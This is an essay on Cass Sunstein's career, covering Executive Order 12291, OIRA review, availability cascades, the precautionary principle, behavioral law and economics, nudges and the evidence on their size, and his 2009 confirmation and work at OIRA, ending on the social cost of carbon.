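# Cass Sunstein: his career in law, government and behavioral science, and his route to writing about AI

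## Education, clerkships and the Chicago years, 1975 to 2008

Cass Sunstein (born 1954) is an American legal scholar who has written for more than four decades about how governments should handle risk. From 2009 to 2012, he ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations. People debating how to regulate new technology, including artificial intelligence, keep returning to questions he took up long before: how much evidence of harm a government should have before it acts, and how far it should follow the public's fears. He came to these questions through administrative law, the law that limits what government agencies may do.

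Sunstein graduated from Harvard College in 1975, having studied English, and from Harvard Law School in 1978. As a law student he was a research assistant to Stephen Breyer, then a Harvard professor and later a Supreme Court justice, who was finishing a casebook on administrative law. In *Administrative Law, OIRA, and Politics*, a 2022 interview with the Harvard Undergraduate Law Review, Sunstein says lawyers already asked what restrictions bind an agency such as the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and he credits Breyer with adding the questions of what the agency was for and how it could do its job better.

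Sunstein then clerked for Benjamin Kaplan of the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court (1978 to 1979) and Thurgood Marshall of the US Supreme Court (1979 to 1980). Sunstein says Marshall taught him to look for the people behind an abstract argument. He also says he changed Marshall's mind only once. They had argued over a technical case for about three hours and Sunstein had lost, but when the final vote came, Marshall asked him about it again, reread the briefs and switched to the dissent that afternoon.

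### The Justice Department and Executive Order 12291

Sunstein then worked for a year at the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on what the law allows. Ronald Reagan became president in January 1981 and wanted less regulation. Sunstein recalled in *The Stunning Triumph of Cost-Benefit Analysis* (2012) that Reagan had few means of getting it because the federal bureaucracy was large and decentralized. Congress often gives the power to write rules to agency heads rather than the president. Reagan responded by signing Executive Order 12291 on February 17, 1981.

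The order made cost-benefit analysis the test for new rules, which means listing and, where possible, pricing a rule's good and bad effects to judge whether it is worth having. Agencies could regulate only if the potential benefits to society outweighed the costs. They also had to choose the least costly way of reaching a given goal and set their priorities to maximize net benefits (benefits minus costs).

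These demands can conflict. Suppose a limit on factory emissions would cost companies $100 million a year and bring health benefits worth $150 million. It passes the first test because its benefits exceed its costs by $50 million. If a looser limit would cost $40 million and bring $120 million in benefits, its net benefit would be $80 million, and an agency trying to maximize net benefits would choose the looser one. The comparison depends on the dollar values used, and valuing a health benefit means putting a price on a smaller chance of early death.

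For each "major" rule, the agency had to write all this up in a Regulatory Impact Analysis, including cheaper alternatives. Reagan had the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the president's budget office, check these analyses, and the work soon went to an office within it, the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA). Congress had just created OIRA in the Paperwork Reduction Act of 1980, chiefly to limit the number of forms the government makes people fill in. Reagan's order made OIRA the White House office that reviews draft federal regulations before agencies issue them.

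It was unclear whether a president could legally do this, because a White House official who makes a decision that Congress assigned to an agency head may be breaking the statute. Four days before the signing, the Office of Legal Counsel approved the order in *Proposed Executive Order Entitled "Federal Regulation"* (1981). The office relied on the president's constitutional duty to "take Care that the Laws be faithfully executed", which the Supreme Court had read in *Myers v. United States* (1926) as a power to supervise and guide executive officials. Requiring an agency to write an analysis was easy to justify, since that constrains its decision only indirectly. Requiring it to follow the analysis was harder to justify, but the office approved that too, for two reasons. The order applied only "to the extent permitted by law", so a statute that ruled out weighing costs would prevail. And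 the agency head, not the president, would still do the calculating and make the final judgment.

OMB could therefore object, record its disapproval and make an agency delay a rule while the agency replied, but it could not overrule the agency. Its formal role was "advisory and consultative". But according to the same opinion, a president may tell appointees that they will lose their jobs if they do not base their decisions on his policies, so agency heads had reason to follow OMB's advice.

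Sunstein's contribution to the opinion is hard to measure. Harvard Law School writes in a profile that he "helped advise" on the order. Sunstein described a slightly larger role, telling the Harvard Undergraduate Law Review that he was the person who "staffed the legal assessment". Larry L. Simms, the office's acting head, signed the memorandum, which does not mention Sunstein. Sunstein was 26 at the time. He remembers wondering whether centralized review was a good idea "and how we would know", and later that year he published a law review article on it, *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Separation of Powers* (1981).

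In his book *The Cost-Benefit Revolution*, Sunstein later called the order "by far the most important" of three defining moments in the spread of cost-benefit analysis. The political scientist Andrew Rudalevige (2018), in *Beyond Structure and Process*, gives the order less weight, tracing OIRA's effectiveness more to a decade of experiments by earlier presidents than to a single order.

The order was bitterly controversial in 1981, especially among Democrats, some of whom expected it to gut health and environmental protection. Bill Clinton nevertheless kept its core in a replacement order in 1993, and in 2012 Sunstein wrote that both parties accepted cost-benefit analysis as part of the "informal constitution" of American regulation. That now looks too confident, because although Clinton's order remains formally in force, Fraas, Lutter and Viscusi (2026) describe in *Another Trump Turn from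 Reaganism* how the Trump administration works around it. A January 2025 order requires agencies to repeal ten rules for each new one and compares only the costs of the new and repealed rules, so the benefits of the repealed rules are not counted. In January 2026 the EPA issued limits on gas turbine emissions without putting a dollar value on the health effects.

### Chicago and Richard Posner

Sunstein doubted that he could get a teaching job because he had not made the *Harvard Law Review*, and membership in that student-run journal was then close to a requirement. His Supreme Court clerkship helped, because top law schools interviewed clerks at the Court itself, away from the crowded annual hiring fair. The University of Chicago wanted younger faculty and was ready to take some risks. Gerhard Casper, then dean of its law school, told Harvard Magazine (*Cass Sunstein on the constitution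 in the 21st century*) that he noticed Sunstein's subtlety and range, and that public law was "even then his great love".

Sunstein started at the University of Chicago as an assistant professor of law in 1981, joined the political science department in 1983, and became a full professor in both in 1985. Chicago gave him a named chair in jurisprudence in 1988. He stayed until he moved to Harvard in the fall of 2008.

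Chicago was the home of law and economics, which uses economic theory to study the effects of legal rules. Its leading figure, Richard Posner, had joined the faculty in 1969 and published the field's founding textbook, *Economic Analysis of Law*, in 1973. He became a federal appeals judge in the year Sunstein arrived but kept teaching. In the University of Chicago Law School's *The Many Sides of Richard Posner* (2026), his fellow judge Frank Easterbrook calls him an "economic imperialist", someone who thought economics could analyze everything, including family life.

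In *On Richard Posner*, written days after Posner's death that November, Sunstein (2026) says he learned from Posner to ask what the consequences of every law are. If a city adopts rent control, for example, what happens to tenants? Sunstein writes that before Posner, law professors tended to ask which values a rule embodied or whether it fit their intuitions. Eulogies tend to be generous, and this one probably gives Posner's predecessors too little credit, but the influence is easy to believe because cost-benefit analysis also evaluates regulations by their consequences.

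Arguments at Chicago could be harsh. At a dinner at Posner's house, the economist George Stigler asked Sunstein, then a new assistant professor, what he taught. When Sunstein said welfare law, Stigler replied that nobody in the United States was poor. The argument became so unpleasant that Posner, who probably agreed with Stigler, stepped in to help Sunstein. Sunstein and Posner also disagreed with each other, mainly about whether people choose as rationally as Chicago economics assumed. Sunstein's doubts about this later led him to work on behavioral economics with Christine Jolls and Richard Thaler.

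### The regulatory state and the modest judge

Sunstein's first book, *After the Rights Revolution* (1990), argued that new regulatory statutes had changed the American constitutional system. By his count, repeated in Harvard Magazine, Congress passed 15 such statutes in the decade before the New Deal, 45 in the 1930s and 120 in the 1970s. Until the New Deal, state courts had done most of the work that agencies do now, through lawsuits over contracts, property and injuries. In his account, power moved from the states to Washington, and from courts and Congress toward the president and the agencies. The idea of a right also shifted, from freedom from government intrusion toward government protection against the hazards of industrial life. Sunstein complained that legal scholars still treated this body of law as an "undifferentiated mass" or as a string of unprincipled exceptions to the free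 market.

Sunstein thought that because so much of the constitution's work happens in legislatures and agencies, judges matter less than law schools suppose. Over the 1990s he developed what he called judicial minimalism, the view that judges should decide the case in front of them on narrow grounds and leave the largest questions open. He was thinking of issues that Americans were still debating, such as the right to die or discrimination against gay people. A narrow ruling would send these issues back to elected officials, who have to give reasons and face voters, instead of ending the argument in court.

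*Romer v. Evans* (1996) was one of his examples. Colorado's voters had amended the state constitution to bar any law protecting gay people from discrimination. The Supreme Court struck down the amendment, reasoning that only hostility to one group could explain it. The Court did not say whether states could still make gay sex a crime, which a 1986 decision had allowed, or mention marriage.

In his 1989 essay *The Rule of Law as a Law of Rules*, Antonin Scalia, a former Chicago colleague then on the Supreme Court, had already described a drawback of minimalism. He argued that judges should lay down general rules wherever they can, because a ruling confined to its facts leaves everyone else guessing how the law applies to them. Sunstein's approach accepts some of that guessing in exchange for fewer large mistakes by judges. This tradeoff looks better when legislatures are willing to take up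 the questions judges leave open, because otherwise the people affected have to wait for an answer.

### Fear, risk and precaution

*Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) describes one way the public can become badly wrong, which is a problem for a system that relies on public deliberation. Sunstein wrote it with Timur Kuran, an economist who had studied why people hide their real opinions. They started from the availability heuristic, a mental shortcut psychologists had identified, in which people judge how likely something is by how easily an example comes to mind. They added two social processes. In an informational cascade, people who know little about a danger adopt the belief that others seem to hold. In a reputational cascade, people who privately doubt the danger keep quiet or play along to avoid disapproval. Each new expression of alarm makes the danger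 easier to call to mind, so it seems more likely, which produces more alarm. This loop is called an availability cascade, and people who set out to start one are "availability entrepreneurs".

Love Canal, a neighborhood in Niagara Falls, New York, was their main case. A chemical company had buried more than 21,000 tons of waste there between 1942 and 1953, and the city later built a school and some 200 houses on and around the site. Heavy rain made the old canal overflow in 1976. Officials found low levels of carcinogens in basements, which the EPA reported were not threatening. Then in 1978 a resident, Lois Gibbs, began going door to door, and the story reached national television. New York's governor, who was in a close race for re-election, agreed to move 239 families. In 1980 a study that found chromosome damage in 11 of 36 residents leaked to the press before other scientists had reviewed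 it. Reviewers later discredited the study, but by then President Carter had ordered another 700 families relocated. That year Congress passed the Superfund law for cleaning up waste sites, and by 1994 it had allotted $13.6 billion to the program.

On the evidence available in 1999, Kuran and Sunstein thought it unproven that Love Canal had ever posed a significant risk to anyone, while smoking and poor diet were killing hundreds of thousands of Americans a year and causing far less public alarm. They acknowledge that their reading of individual episodes is open to dispute, and note that two critics had defended the science behind another of their cases, the 1989 scare over Alar, a chemical sprayed on apples. They also grant that cascades can do good by drawing attention to a neglected problem, and they list the civil rights movement as an example of the same mechanism. They wanted several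 safeguards: scientific review of risk claims, a public database of risks, cost-benefit analysis, and better protection for civil servants from sudden public demands. The technology investor Marc Andreessen, in *Availability Cascades*, calls the idea of cascades the most important he has met in 20 years and uses it to explain social media.

The article also discusses the response to the 1996 crash of TWA Flight 800, which killed 230 people. Rumors of terrorism led to new airport security measures at a direct cost of about $400 million a year, although no evidence pointed to a bomb. The measures made flying slower and more expensive, so some travelers would drive instead. Because driving is much more dangerous, the measures may have increased deaths on the road. In *Probability Neglect* (2002), Sunstein argued that people miss such tradeoffs partly because, when a possible harm frightens them,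 they focus on how bad it would be and hardly consider how likely it is.

*Laws of Fear* (2005) turned this into an attack on the precautionary principle, a family of ideas with wide support in European and environmental law. Sunstein accepted the mild versions, under which a lack of certainty is no excuse for doing nothing. He rejected the strong version, under which governments must regulate any activity that might harm health or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost high. His objection was that it gives no guidance, not that it is too cautious. A ban on nuclear power guards against accidents, but if utilities burn more coal instead, people breathe dirtier air and the climate warms. The principle therefore forbids both the plants and the ban. It seems to give guidance only because people overlook some of the risks. Sunstein proposed replacing it with cost-benefit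 analysis for most risks and a narrower rule of precaution for potential catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate.

The philosopher Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), replied that the contradiction disappears once the principle properly specifies when a precaution is justified. Steel requires that the standard of evidence and harm used to justify a precaution not also count against it. If the standard is a scientifically plausible route to catastrophe, unchecked greenhouse gas emissions meet it and a carbon tax does not, so the principle supports the tax and raises no objection to it. This is a good answer for climate change, where the harms on the two sides are so unequal. It helps less with the choice between nuclear power and coal, where both options carry grave risks and someone still has to compare them, as Sunstein wanted.

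Dan Kahan, Paul Slovic and two colleagues challenged the book's psychology in their review, *Fear of Democracy* (2006). They argued that people's fears follow their values, so those who prize equality worry about industrial pollution, while those who prize individual freedom worry about the regulations. If that is right, shielding civil servants from public alarm overrides what citizens care about as well as correcting mistakes. Sunstein answered in the same journal that culture mostly works through the mental shortcuts he had described, since people most easily recall the examples their own group talks about.

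## Behavioral law and Nudge, 1998 to today

Sunstein's doubts about rational choice became a research program after Richard Thaler, a founder of behavioral economics, joined Chicago's business school in 1995. Behavioral economics studies how people's actual choices differ from those of a perfectly rational, self-interested person. Legal scholars had criticized that model of people for years, but mostly as opponents of law and economics. In *A Behavioral Approach to Law and Economics* (1998), Christine Jolls, Sunstein and Thaler tried to reform the field from within by keeping its models and changing its assumptions about people. Jolls, the first author, then taught at Harvard Law School.

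"A Behavioral Approach to Law and Economics" describes three limits on human behavior. Bounded rationality means that people have flawed memories and a limited ability to calculate, so they use shortcuts such as the availability heuristic, which are useful on average but fail in predictable ways. Bounded willpower means that people knowingly act against their own long-term interests. For example, most smokers say they would rather not smoke. Bounded self-interest means that people care about fairness, even among strangers, and will pay to punish someone who acts unfairly.

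The authors tested the last of these in their classrooms with the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split $10, and the other accepts or leaves both with nothing. A purely selfish responder would take a penny, but students given free money to divide demanded $1.94 on average. When each student had first put in $5, the average demand rose to between $3.21 and $3.73, depending on the class. Under standard theory, the $5 should make no difference, since it is gone whatever the student decides.

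An earlier experiment by Thaler and others mattered more to lawyers. They gave coffee mugs to half of a class of 44 Cornell students and let the students trade. Since the mugs were handed out at random, about half should have changed hands. Only 15 percent did, and owners asked more than twice what the other students would pay. This tendency to value a thing more once you own it is called the endowment effect.

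It is a problem for the Coase theorem, a central idea of law and economics, which holds that when bargaining is costless, a right ends up with whoever values it most, no matter whom the law gave it to. Suppose a court orders a factory to stop emitting fumes. If the order is worth $100,000 to the neighbor who sued and costs the factory $300,000, the factory should buy the neighbor's consent for a price between those amounts. Jolls and colleagues expected such deals to be rare, because winners feel they have earned their right and often cannot stand the other side. They cited the legal scholar Ward Farnsworth, who had interviewed lawyers from about 20 nuisance cases that went to judgment. The parties had not tried to negotiate after the judgment in any of them. The sample is small, and people who fight a lawsuit to the end are probably more stubborn than most, but it is still hard to explain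 under the standard theory why nobody made an offer.

Posner replied in the same issue of the *Stanford Law Review* that behavioral economics was a list of anomalies without a theory and could explain almost any behavior after the fact. He had a point. The mug experiment yields a clear prediction (fewer trades), but Jolls and colleagues gave only rough guidance on when each of the three limits applies.

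### Outrage and dollars

American juries can award punitive damages on top of compensation, to punish a defendant and deter others. By the 1990s many businesses thought these awards were out of control. One Alabama jury awarded a man $4 million in punitive damages because BMW had sold him a repainted car as new, though he had lost only about $4,000.

In *Assessing Punitive Damages* (1997), Sunstein, Daniel Kahneman and David Schkade looked for the source of the unpredictability. Kahneman was the psychologist who, with Amos Tversky, had identified the availability heuristic, and Schkade taught management at the University of Texas. The three recruited 899 people from the voter rolls of Travis County, Texas, and paid each of them $35 to judge ten short accounts of a customer injured by a company's product. Participants were to assume the customer had already won $200,000 in compensation. One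 group rated how outrageous the company's conduct was, and another rated how severely the company should be punished, both on a scale from 0 to 6. A third group set punitive damages in dollars.

The researchers then had a computer draw random "juries" of 12 people and took the median answer as each jury's verdict. They compared the verdicts of two separate sets of juries on the same cases. The correlation, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for none, was .87 for outrage and .89 for punishment, but only .42 for dollar awards. Rich and poor participants ranked the cases almost identically by the punishment they deserved, as did black, white and Hispanic participants. Women ranked them as men did but were somewhat more severe. In the case that drew the harshest ratings, the median award was $2 million, with a 95 percent range from $500,000 to $15 million.

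Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein (1998), in *Shared Outrage and Erratic Awards*, recognized this as a familiar pattern in judgments on scales without an upper limit. If people rate the loudness of noises with any numbers they like, one may call a noise 10 and another may call it 200. They agree much better if the experimenter first gives them a reference point, which psychologists call a modulus, such as a certain noise that counts as 5. Jurors have no modulus, so each has to decide how many dollars correspond to a given level of anger. Sunstein and colleagues suggested that juries could instead rate a case on a bounded scale, or rank it against standard cases, and leave the conversion into dollars to a formula or to judges.

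Real awards may be more orderly than this suggests. Theodore Eisenberg and colleagues had found that the facts of a case predict the logarithm of the award fairly well. Sunstein and colleagues accepted the finding but replied that defendants pay in dollars, so a modest error in the logarithm can turn a tolerable loss into a disastrous one.

A larger gap in the experiment was that participants did not deliberate. In a follow-up, about 3,000 people discussed cases in groups of six. Sunstein (2024) reports in *The outrage heuristic* that the median of their private views predicted the verdicts badly. Discussion pushed awards up. In 27 percent of cases, the group's award was at least as high as the highest figure any member had favored beforehand. One jury whose members started between $200,000 and $10 million settled on $50 million. The original method was therefore wrong about how juries reach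 a dollar amount, but the follow-up strengthens the case against letting juries set that amount.

Exxon paid for the 1997 study while it was fighting a $5 billion punitive award over the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill. The authors disclosed the funding and said the company bore no responsibility for their conclusions. The Supreme Court cut what remained of the award in 2008 and, in a footnote, declined to rely on mock-jury research that Exxon had helped fund. Sunstein and Kahneman later extended the subject to unwanted variation in all kinds of professional judgment in their book *Noise*.

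### No neutral cafeteria

The 1998 article was cautious about helping people who choose badly. It called its position "anti-antipaternalism", arguing that human error weakens the blanket objection to paternalism but that officials make errors too. In *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron*, Sunstein and Thaler (2003) proposed steering people toward choices that they themselves would judge good for them, without removing any options.

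Sunstein and Thaler begin by denying that people nearly always choose what is best for them. Thaler and the economist Shlomo Benartzi had shown employees the likely retirement income from three unlabeled investment portfolios: their own, their colleagues' average, and their colleagues' median. Only 20 percent preferred their own to the median.

Sunstein and Thaler next argued that no setting for a choice is neutral. In their example, a cafeteria director notices that customers take more of whatever comes first. She can arrange the food to make them better off, arrange it at random, or try to make them as fat as possible. She may not be able to give them what they would have chosen anyway, because if the order shapes their choices, there may be no prior choice to match. Lawmakers are in the same position, because the law has to say what happens when people do nothing. New Jersey's standard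 car insurance came with a limited right to sue and a lower premium, and only about 20 percent of drivers paid extra for the full right. Pennsylvania made the full right standard, and 75 percent of drivers kept it. Sunstein and Thaler saw no reason to think that people in the two states wanted different things.

Sunstein and Thaler thought that the employer or the state would still be deciding what is good for people if it made everyone choose, because some people would rather not.

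Sunstein and Thaler's argument does not establish that paternalism is inevitable. Influence may be unavoidable, but they define paternalism as influence that aims to make the chooser better off, and a cafeteria director who arranges the dishes at random has no such aim. They can still argue more modestly that, since the director has to choose some order, she may as well choose one that does some good. That is persuasive when the choice is between fruit and cake, but weaker where the person setting the order has interests of her own or where people disagree about what is good.

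*Nudge* (2008) brought the argument to a general audience and introduced terms for it. Choice architecture is the design of the setting in which people choose, such as the order of options or what happens if they do nothing. A nudge steers people's choices while leaving them free to choose otherwise and without changing their material incentives. A reminder about a doctor's appointment therefore counts as a nudge, but a cigarette tax does not. In the 2021 revision, *The Final Edition*, Thaler and Sunstein added a chapter on "sludge", meaning paperwork and other friction that keeps people from getting what they want. They also made clear that they do not favor every helpful-looking default; for example, they opposed presuming consent to organ donation and preferred to ask people.

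### What happens when saving is the default

Their favorite example was the 401(k), a retirement account that American employers offer and often add money to. Employees traditionally had to fill in a form to join. Madrian and Shea (2001), in *The Power of Suggestion*, studied a large company that began enrolling new employees unless they opted out. Participation was 49 percent among people hired in the year before the change and 86 percent among those hired after it. The earlier group had had more time to sign up, so the comparison probably understates the effect.

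The same inertia held down how much people saved. The company had set the default contribution at 3 percent of pay, in a low-risk money market fund. Most of the new employees stayed at 3 percent, a rate that fewer than 1 percent of earlier employees had picked. Suppose 100 workers each earn $40,000. If 49 of them join on their own and save 6 percent, they save a total of $117,600 a year. If 86 join by default and save 3 percent, the total falls to $103,200, even though more people participate. Madrian and Shea warned, in a passage Econlib quotes, that the default might lower total 401(k) savings within a few years.

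Employers can raise the default rate or have it climb automatically each year, and many now do. The long-run gain is still small. Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller than We Thought?*, followed employees at nine firms that introduced such policies. They compared 62,430 people hired in the year after the change with 55,937 hired in the year before, according to the trade publication PLANSPONSOR. Many people left their jobs before the employer's contributions were fully theirs, and many withdrew their savings when they left. In a version of the paper posted by Laibson and Beshears (2024), automatic enrollment raised long-run saving by 0.6 percent of income, or $300 a year for someone earning $50,000. Automatic increases added another 0.2 percent, since only 39 percent of the employees concerned accepted even the first increase. Laibson still considers the policies a net benefit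 to workers, but told PLANSPONSOR that they do not build long-run wealth.

### Governments take it up

In 2010 the British government under David Cameron set up the Behavioural Insights Team, soon known as the Nudge Unit. Thaler and Sunstein both advised it. Much of its early work was rewriting official letters and testing the versions against each other. In a trial with more than 100,000 people who owed tax, the best-performing letter told them, truthfully, that nine out of ten people paid on time and that they were in the small minority who had not. It raised the share who paid within a few weeks by about five percentage points. The Obama administration created a similar team in 2014, and by 2018 the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, had counted about 200 public bodies worldwide that applied behavioral science to policy.

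The retirement default went furthest. According to the NBER's *Nudges and Retirement Saving*, 40 percent of private industry workers in the United States are now in plans with automatic enrollment, and a 2022 law requires employers to nudge employees this way in most new 401(k) plans.

### How large are the effects?

The most ambitious attempt to average the effects of nudges is *The Effectiveness of Nudging* (2022), by Stephanie Mertens and colleagues, which pooled more than 200 studies. The overall effect was 0.43, measured by Cohen's d, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread among individuals. With bell-shaped data, an effect of that size would put the average nudged person ahead of about 67 percent of people who weren't nudged, compared with 50 percent if nudges had no effect. Changes to the structure of a choice, such as defaults, had larger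 effects (0.54) than giving people information (0.34).

But journals prefer positive results. A small study reaches statistical significance only if it finds a large effect, so if small studies without significant results go unpublished, the published average is too high. Maximilian Maier and colleagues reanalyzed the same data later in 2022, using statistical models that estimate the missing results. Their corrected figure was 0.04, with a plausible range from 0 to 0.14. At 0.04, the average nudged person is ahead of about 52 percent of people who were not nudged.

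Such corrections depend on assumptions about which studies go unpublished, and an average over cafeteria layouts, tax letters and pension defaults is a poor guide to any one of them. Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos avoided the first problem in *RCTs to Scale* (2022) by obtaining every trial that two large American nudge units had run, whether or not it succeeded. The 126 trials covered 23 million people. The nudges raised the share of people who did the desired thing by an average of 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in nudge trials from academic journals. DellaVigna and Linos attributed about 70 percent of the gap to selective publication, made worse by small samples, and most of the rest to differences in the nudges themselves.

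The 1.4-point figure is the best guide to what a government can expect from a better letter or reminder, and since these cost almost nothing, they are often worth sending. It is a weaker guide to the effect of defaults, which the units rarely got to change. Defaults can change behavior a great deal, as the jump to 86 percent shows, but that doesn't mean they achieve their purpose, and their effect on retirement wealth has so far been disappointing.

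### The critics, and Sunstein's reply

The economist Riccardo Rebonato doubts that nudges leave people as free as promised. In *Taking Liberties* (2012) he argues that a right to opt out means little if the planner is counting on people not to use it. Defaults work because of inertia, which also keeps people in a plan when they would be better off outside it.

The philosopher Sarah Conly criticizes Sunstein and Thaler from the other side. In *Against Autonomy* (2013), she asks why harmful options should stay open if people are as bad at pursuing their own goals as Sunstein and Thaler say. She would ban cigarettes. Years earlier, in a post quoted by the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, Sunstein had explained that he stopped short of bans because governments make mistakes too, and freedom of choice protects people from them. He therefore thought libertarian paternalists should oppose New York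 City's ban on trans fats in restaurants. This is a good argument for letting people opt out. It also makes Rebonato's question more pressing, because the option protects few people if few use it.

A newer objection is political. Nick Chater and George Loewenstein, behavioral scientists who had promoted nudges themselves, argued in *The i-frame and the s-frame* (2022) that their field had erred by treating social problems as failures of individual choice (the "i-frame") when the causes lie in rules and incentives (the "s-frame"). They wrote that companies that profit from the existing rules favor this focus on individuals. The oil company BP, for example, promoted the idea of a personal carbon footprint. The historian Trevor Jackson was harsher in the *New York Review of Books*. He wrote that a decade or more went by without meaningful action on climate change or inequality, "but a lot of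 calorie counts got displayed", and that behavioral economists had strengthened free-market thinking and given Democrats a substitute for politics.

Sunstein (2026) answered Jackson in November, in *Nudging and Its Discontents*. He praised Rebonato and Conly and focused his rebuttals on the charge that nudging is a distraction. He wrote that the Obama administration did act, and that most of the more than 2,000 regulations his office saw through were not nudges. He argued that nobody thinks nudging is all a government should do, and that someone can favor both fuel economy labels and fuel economy standards. He found no reliable evidence that nudges crowd out stronger measures, and wrote that he had not seen it happen "even *once*" in North America or Europe. He granted that some nudges fail, but said that others have big effects.

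This refutes Jackson's claim that nothing meaningful was done, and any suggestion that Sunstein himself opposes regulation. It is a weaker answer to Chater and Loewenstein, whose complaint is about where attention goes, whatever the advocates of nudging believe. There is also some evidence of crowding out. *Nudging Out Support for a Carbon Tax* (2019), by David Hagmann, Emily Ho and Loewenstein, reported that people were less willing to back the tax when they could also choose a nudge toward green energy. The effect shrank once they learned how little the nudge would achieve. These experiments measured stated opinions, and no one has shown that a legislature dropped a tax because a nudge was available. Sunstein may therefore be right about what he has seen in practice, but the claim that there is "no reliable evidence" is still too strong.

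Sunstein is right that some nudges have big effects, but that does not help an official predict which ones will, and the averages suggest that most will not. Retirement saving shows why the choice of tool matters. Australia requires employers to pay 12 percent of wages into workers' retirement accounts, 20 times the 0.6 percent that Laibson and his coauthors found for automatic enrollment. The true gain is smaller than 12 percent, because some of that money would otherwise have been wages or other savings. Sunstein can consistently support both policies, but a government with time to pass only one pension bill would have to choose between them.

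## Harvard and government service, 2008 to 2024

Sunstein moved to Harvard Law School in the fall of 2008, a few months after *Nudge* came out. He also became director of its new Program on Risk Regulation, with plans to study dangers such as workplace accidents, terrorism, climate change and infectious disease. He had little time for the program because Barack Obama, a friend from when both taught law at Chicago, won the presidency that November. By January newspapers were reporting that Sunstein would run OIRA, the White House office that reviews draft regulations.

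### The confirmation fight

The first objections came from progressive legal scholars and environmentalists. Consumer groups also questioned his reliance on cost-benefit analysis, according to Government Executive's *Senate confirms key regulatory nominee* (2009). A common worry on the left is that a rule's benefits, such as cleaner air or a safer workplace, are harder to put a price on than its costs to companies.

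Conservatives caused the delay, and their main complaint was about Sunstein's views on animal rights. In *Animal Rights*, a book he edited with the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, he had suggested that people should be able to sue on an animal's behalf. Cruelty was already illegal, but someone who saw a neighbor beating a dog generally had no right to sue. The proposal had little to do with the job, since Congress and the courts decide who may sue, but farm groups and Saxby Chambliss, a Republican senator from Georgia, objected to it. A Senate committee had approved Sunstein in May 2009 with one dissenting vote, but Chambliss placed a hold on the nomination to keep it from a full Senate vote. He lifted the hold in July, as Fox News' *Senate Confirms Obama's Pick for Regulatory Czar* reported, but John Cornyn of Texas had also placed one.

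The Senate voted 63 to 35 on September 9 to end the delay. The Congressional Record (2009) lists Chambliss among the 35. The Senate confirmed Sunstein the next day by 57 to 40, with only five Republicans in favor, according to Harvard Law School's *Sunstein confirmed as Washington regulator*. The television host Glenn Beck repeatedly called him "the most dangerous man in America".

*Conspiracy Theories*, a 2008 paper by Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule, a Harvard law professor, also drew attacks. They cited a poll in which 49 percent of New York City residents said that US officials had known the September 11 attacks were coming and had deliberately failed to act. Sunstein and Vermeule argued that people who believe such things are often badly informed rather than irrational, because they hear only from one another. They said that these groups become more extreme as doubters leave, and that the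 remaining members distrust official denials. They also proposed "cognitive infiltration", in which government agents or their allies would join the groups, online or in person, and raise doubts about the theory.

Harvard Magazine is too kind to the paper when it writes that civil libertarians overlooked the word "cognitive" and took "infiltration" literally. The paper considered letting officials join political discussions anonymously or under false names. Secret participation gives citizens a good reason to suspect their government, so the proposal could easily have increased the suspicion it was meant to reduce.

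### What happened to a draft rule

Sunstein (2013), in *The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs*, described how OIRA reviewed regulations while he ran it. The office had about 45 people, almost all career civil servants, and reviewed 740 draft rules in 2011.

OIRA reviewed only "significant" rules, so if the EPA drafted a limit on pollution from power plants, OIRA first had to decide whether the limit was significant. A rule qualified automatically if it had an economic effect of $100 million or more in a year. A rule with a smaller effect could qualify if it raised new legal or policy questions or interfered with another agency's plans. Once the EPA had formally submitted the draft, the public could usually see within a day that OIRA had it.

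An OIRA desk officer then sent the draft around the government. The Energy Department might know whether the limit would threaten the electricity supply, and the Justice Department might know whether it would survive a lawsuit. The president's Council of Economic Advisers might think the cost estimate too low. The EPA could accept these comments or argue against them. Companies, advocacy groups and local governments could also ask for a meeting. OIRA staff listened at these meetings but did not answer questions or state a position. If the agencies' staff could not agree, they could "elevate" the dispute to more senior officials and, in very rare cases, to cabinet members or the president.

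OIRA had 90 days to clear the draft, return it with a public letter, or encourage the agency to withdraw it. The head of OMB could add 30 days, and the agency could ask for an extension of any length. Once OIRA cleared a proposed rule, the agency published it for public comment. The agency then revised the rule and sent the final version through the same review.

From January 2009 to August 2012, OIRA reviewed 2,304 regulatory actions. It cleared 14 percent without change and 76 percent with changes, and agencies withdrew 7 percent. The counts do not distinguish minor edits from major ones. Fewer than one in five rules had a large enough economic effect to require a full cost-benefit analysis. Sunstein says most of the work therefore dealt with other issues, such as legal problems and whether the agency had considered alternatives.

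### Executive Order 13563

On January 18, 2011, Obama signed Executive Order 13563, *Improving Regulation and Regulatory Review*. Sunstein helped create it and later called it "a kind of mini-constitution for the regulatory state". It kept the cost-benefit tests of Clinton's 1993 order, which required only that a rule's benefits "justify" its costs, whereas Reagan's order had required them to "outweigh" the costs.

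The new order also let agencies consider values that are hard or impossible to quantify, including fairness and human dignity. It directed them to seek the public's views earlier, even before proposing a rule, and to use the internet more for comments. Agencies also had to review their existing rules for ones to simplify, strengthen or repeal.

A 2010 Justice Department rule shows why dignity matters to the calculation. It required new public bathrooms to have enough space for wheelchair users to move onto the toilet from the side, which many can do without help. The department conceded that the costs it could price were well above the benefits it could price, but it went ahead because it thought independence and freedom from humiliation were worth the difference. In a 2012 rule against prison rape, the department tried to put a dollar value on preventing the crime, but said the figure left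 out dignity and fairness.

An agency could use this approach to justify almost any rule if it only had to mention dignity. A break-even calculation makes the judgment easier to check. Suppose a bathroom rule costs $20 million a year more than its priced benefits, and people would use the extra space 40 million times a year. The rule is worth having if each use is worth at least 50 cents to the person. Officials still have to decide whether each use is worth that much, but others can see their assumption and dispute it.

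### Putting a price on carbon

Climate rules raised a different difficulty because economists' estimates of the damage from carbon dioxide depended heavily on their assumptions. In 2009 the administration brought together six White House offices, including OMB, and six agencies to agree on a figure. This social cost of carbon is the estimated damage, in dollars, from emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide, including harm to farming, health, property and ecosystems. As Johnson and Hope (2012) explain, these were the first official estimates of their kind. Agencies could now calculate a rule's climate benefits by multiplying the tons of carbon dioxide it would prevent by this figure.

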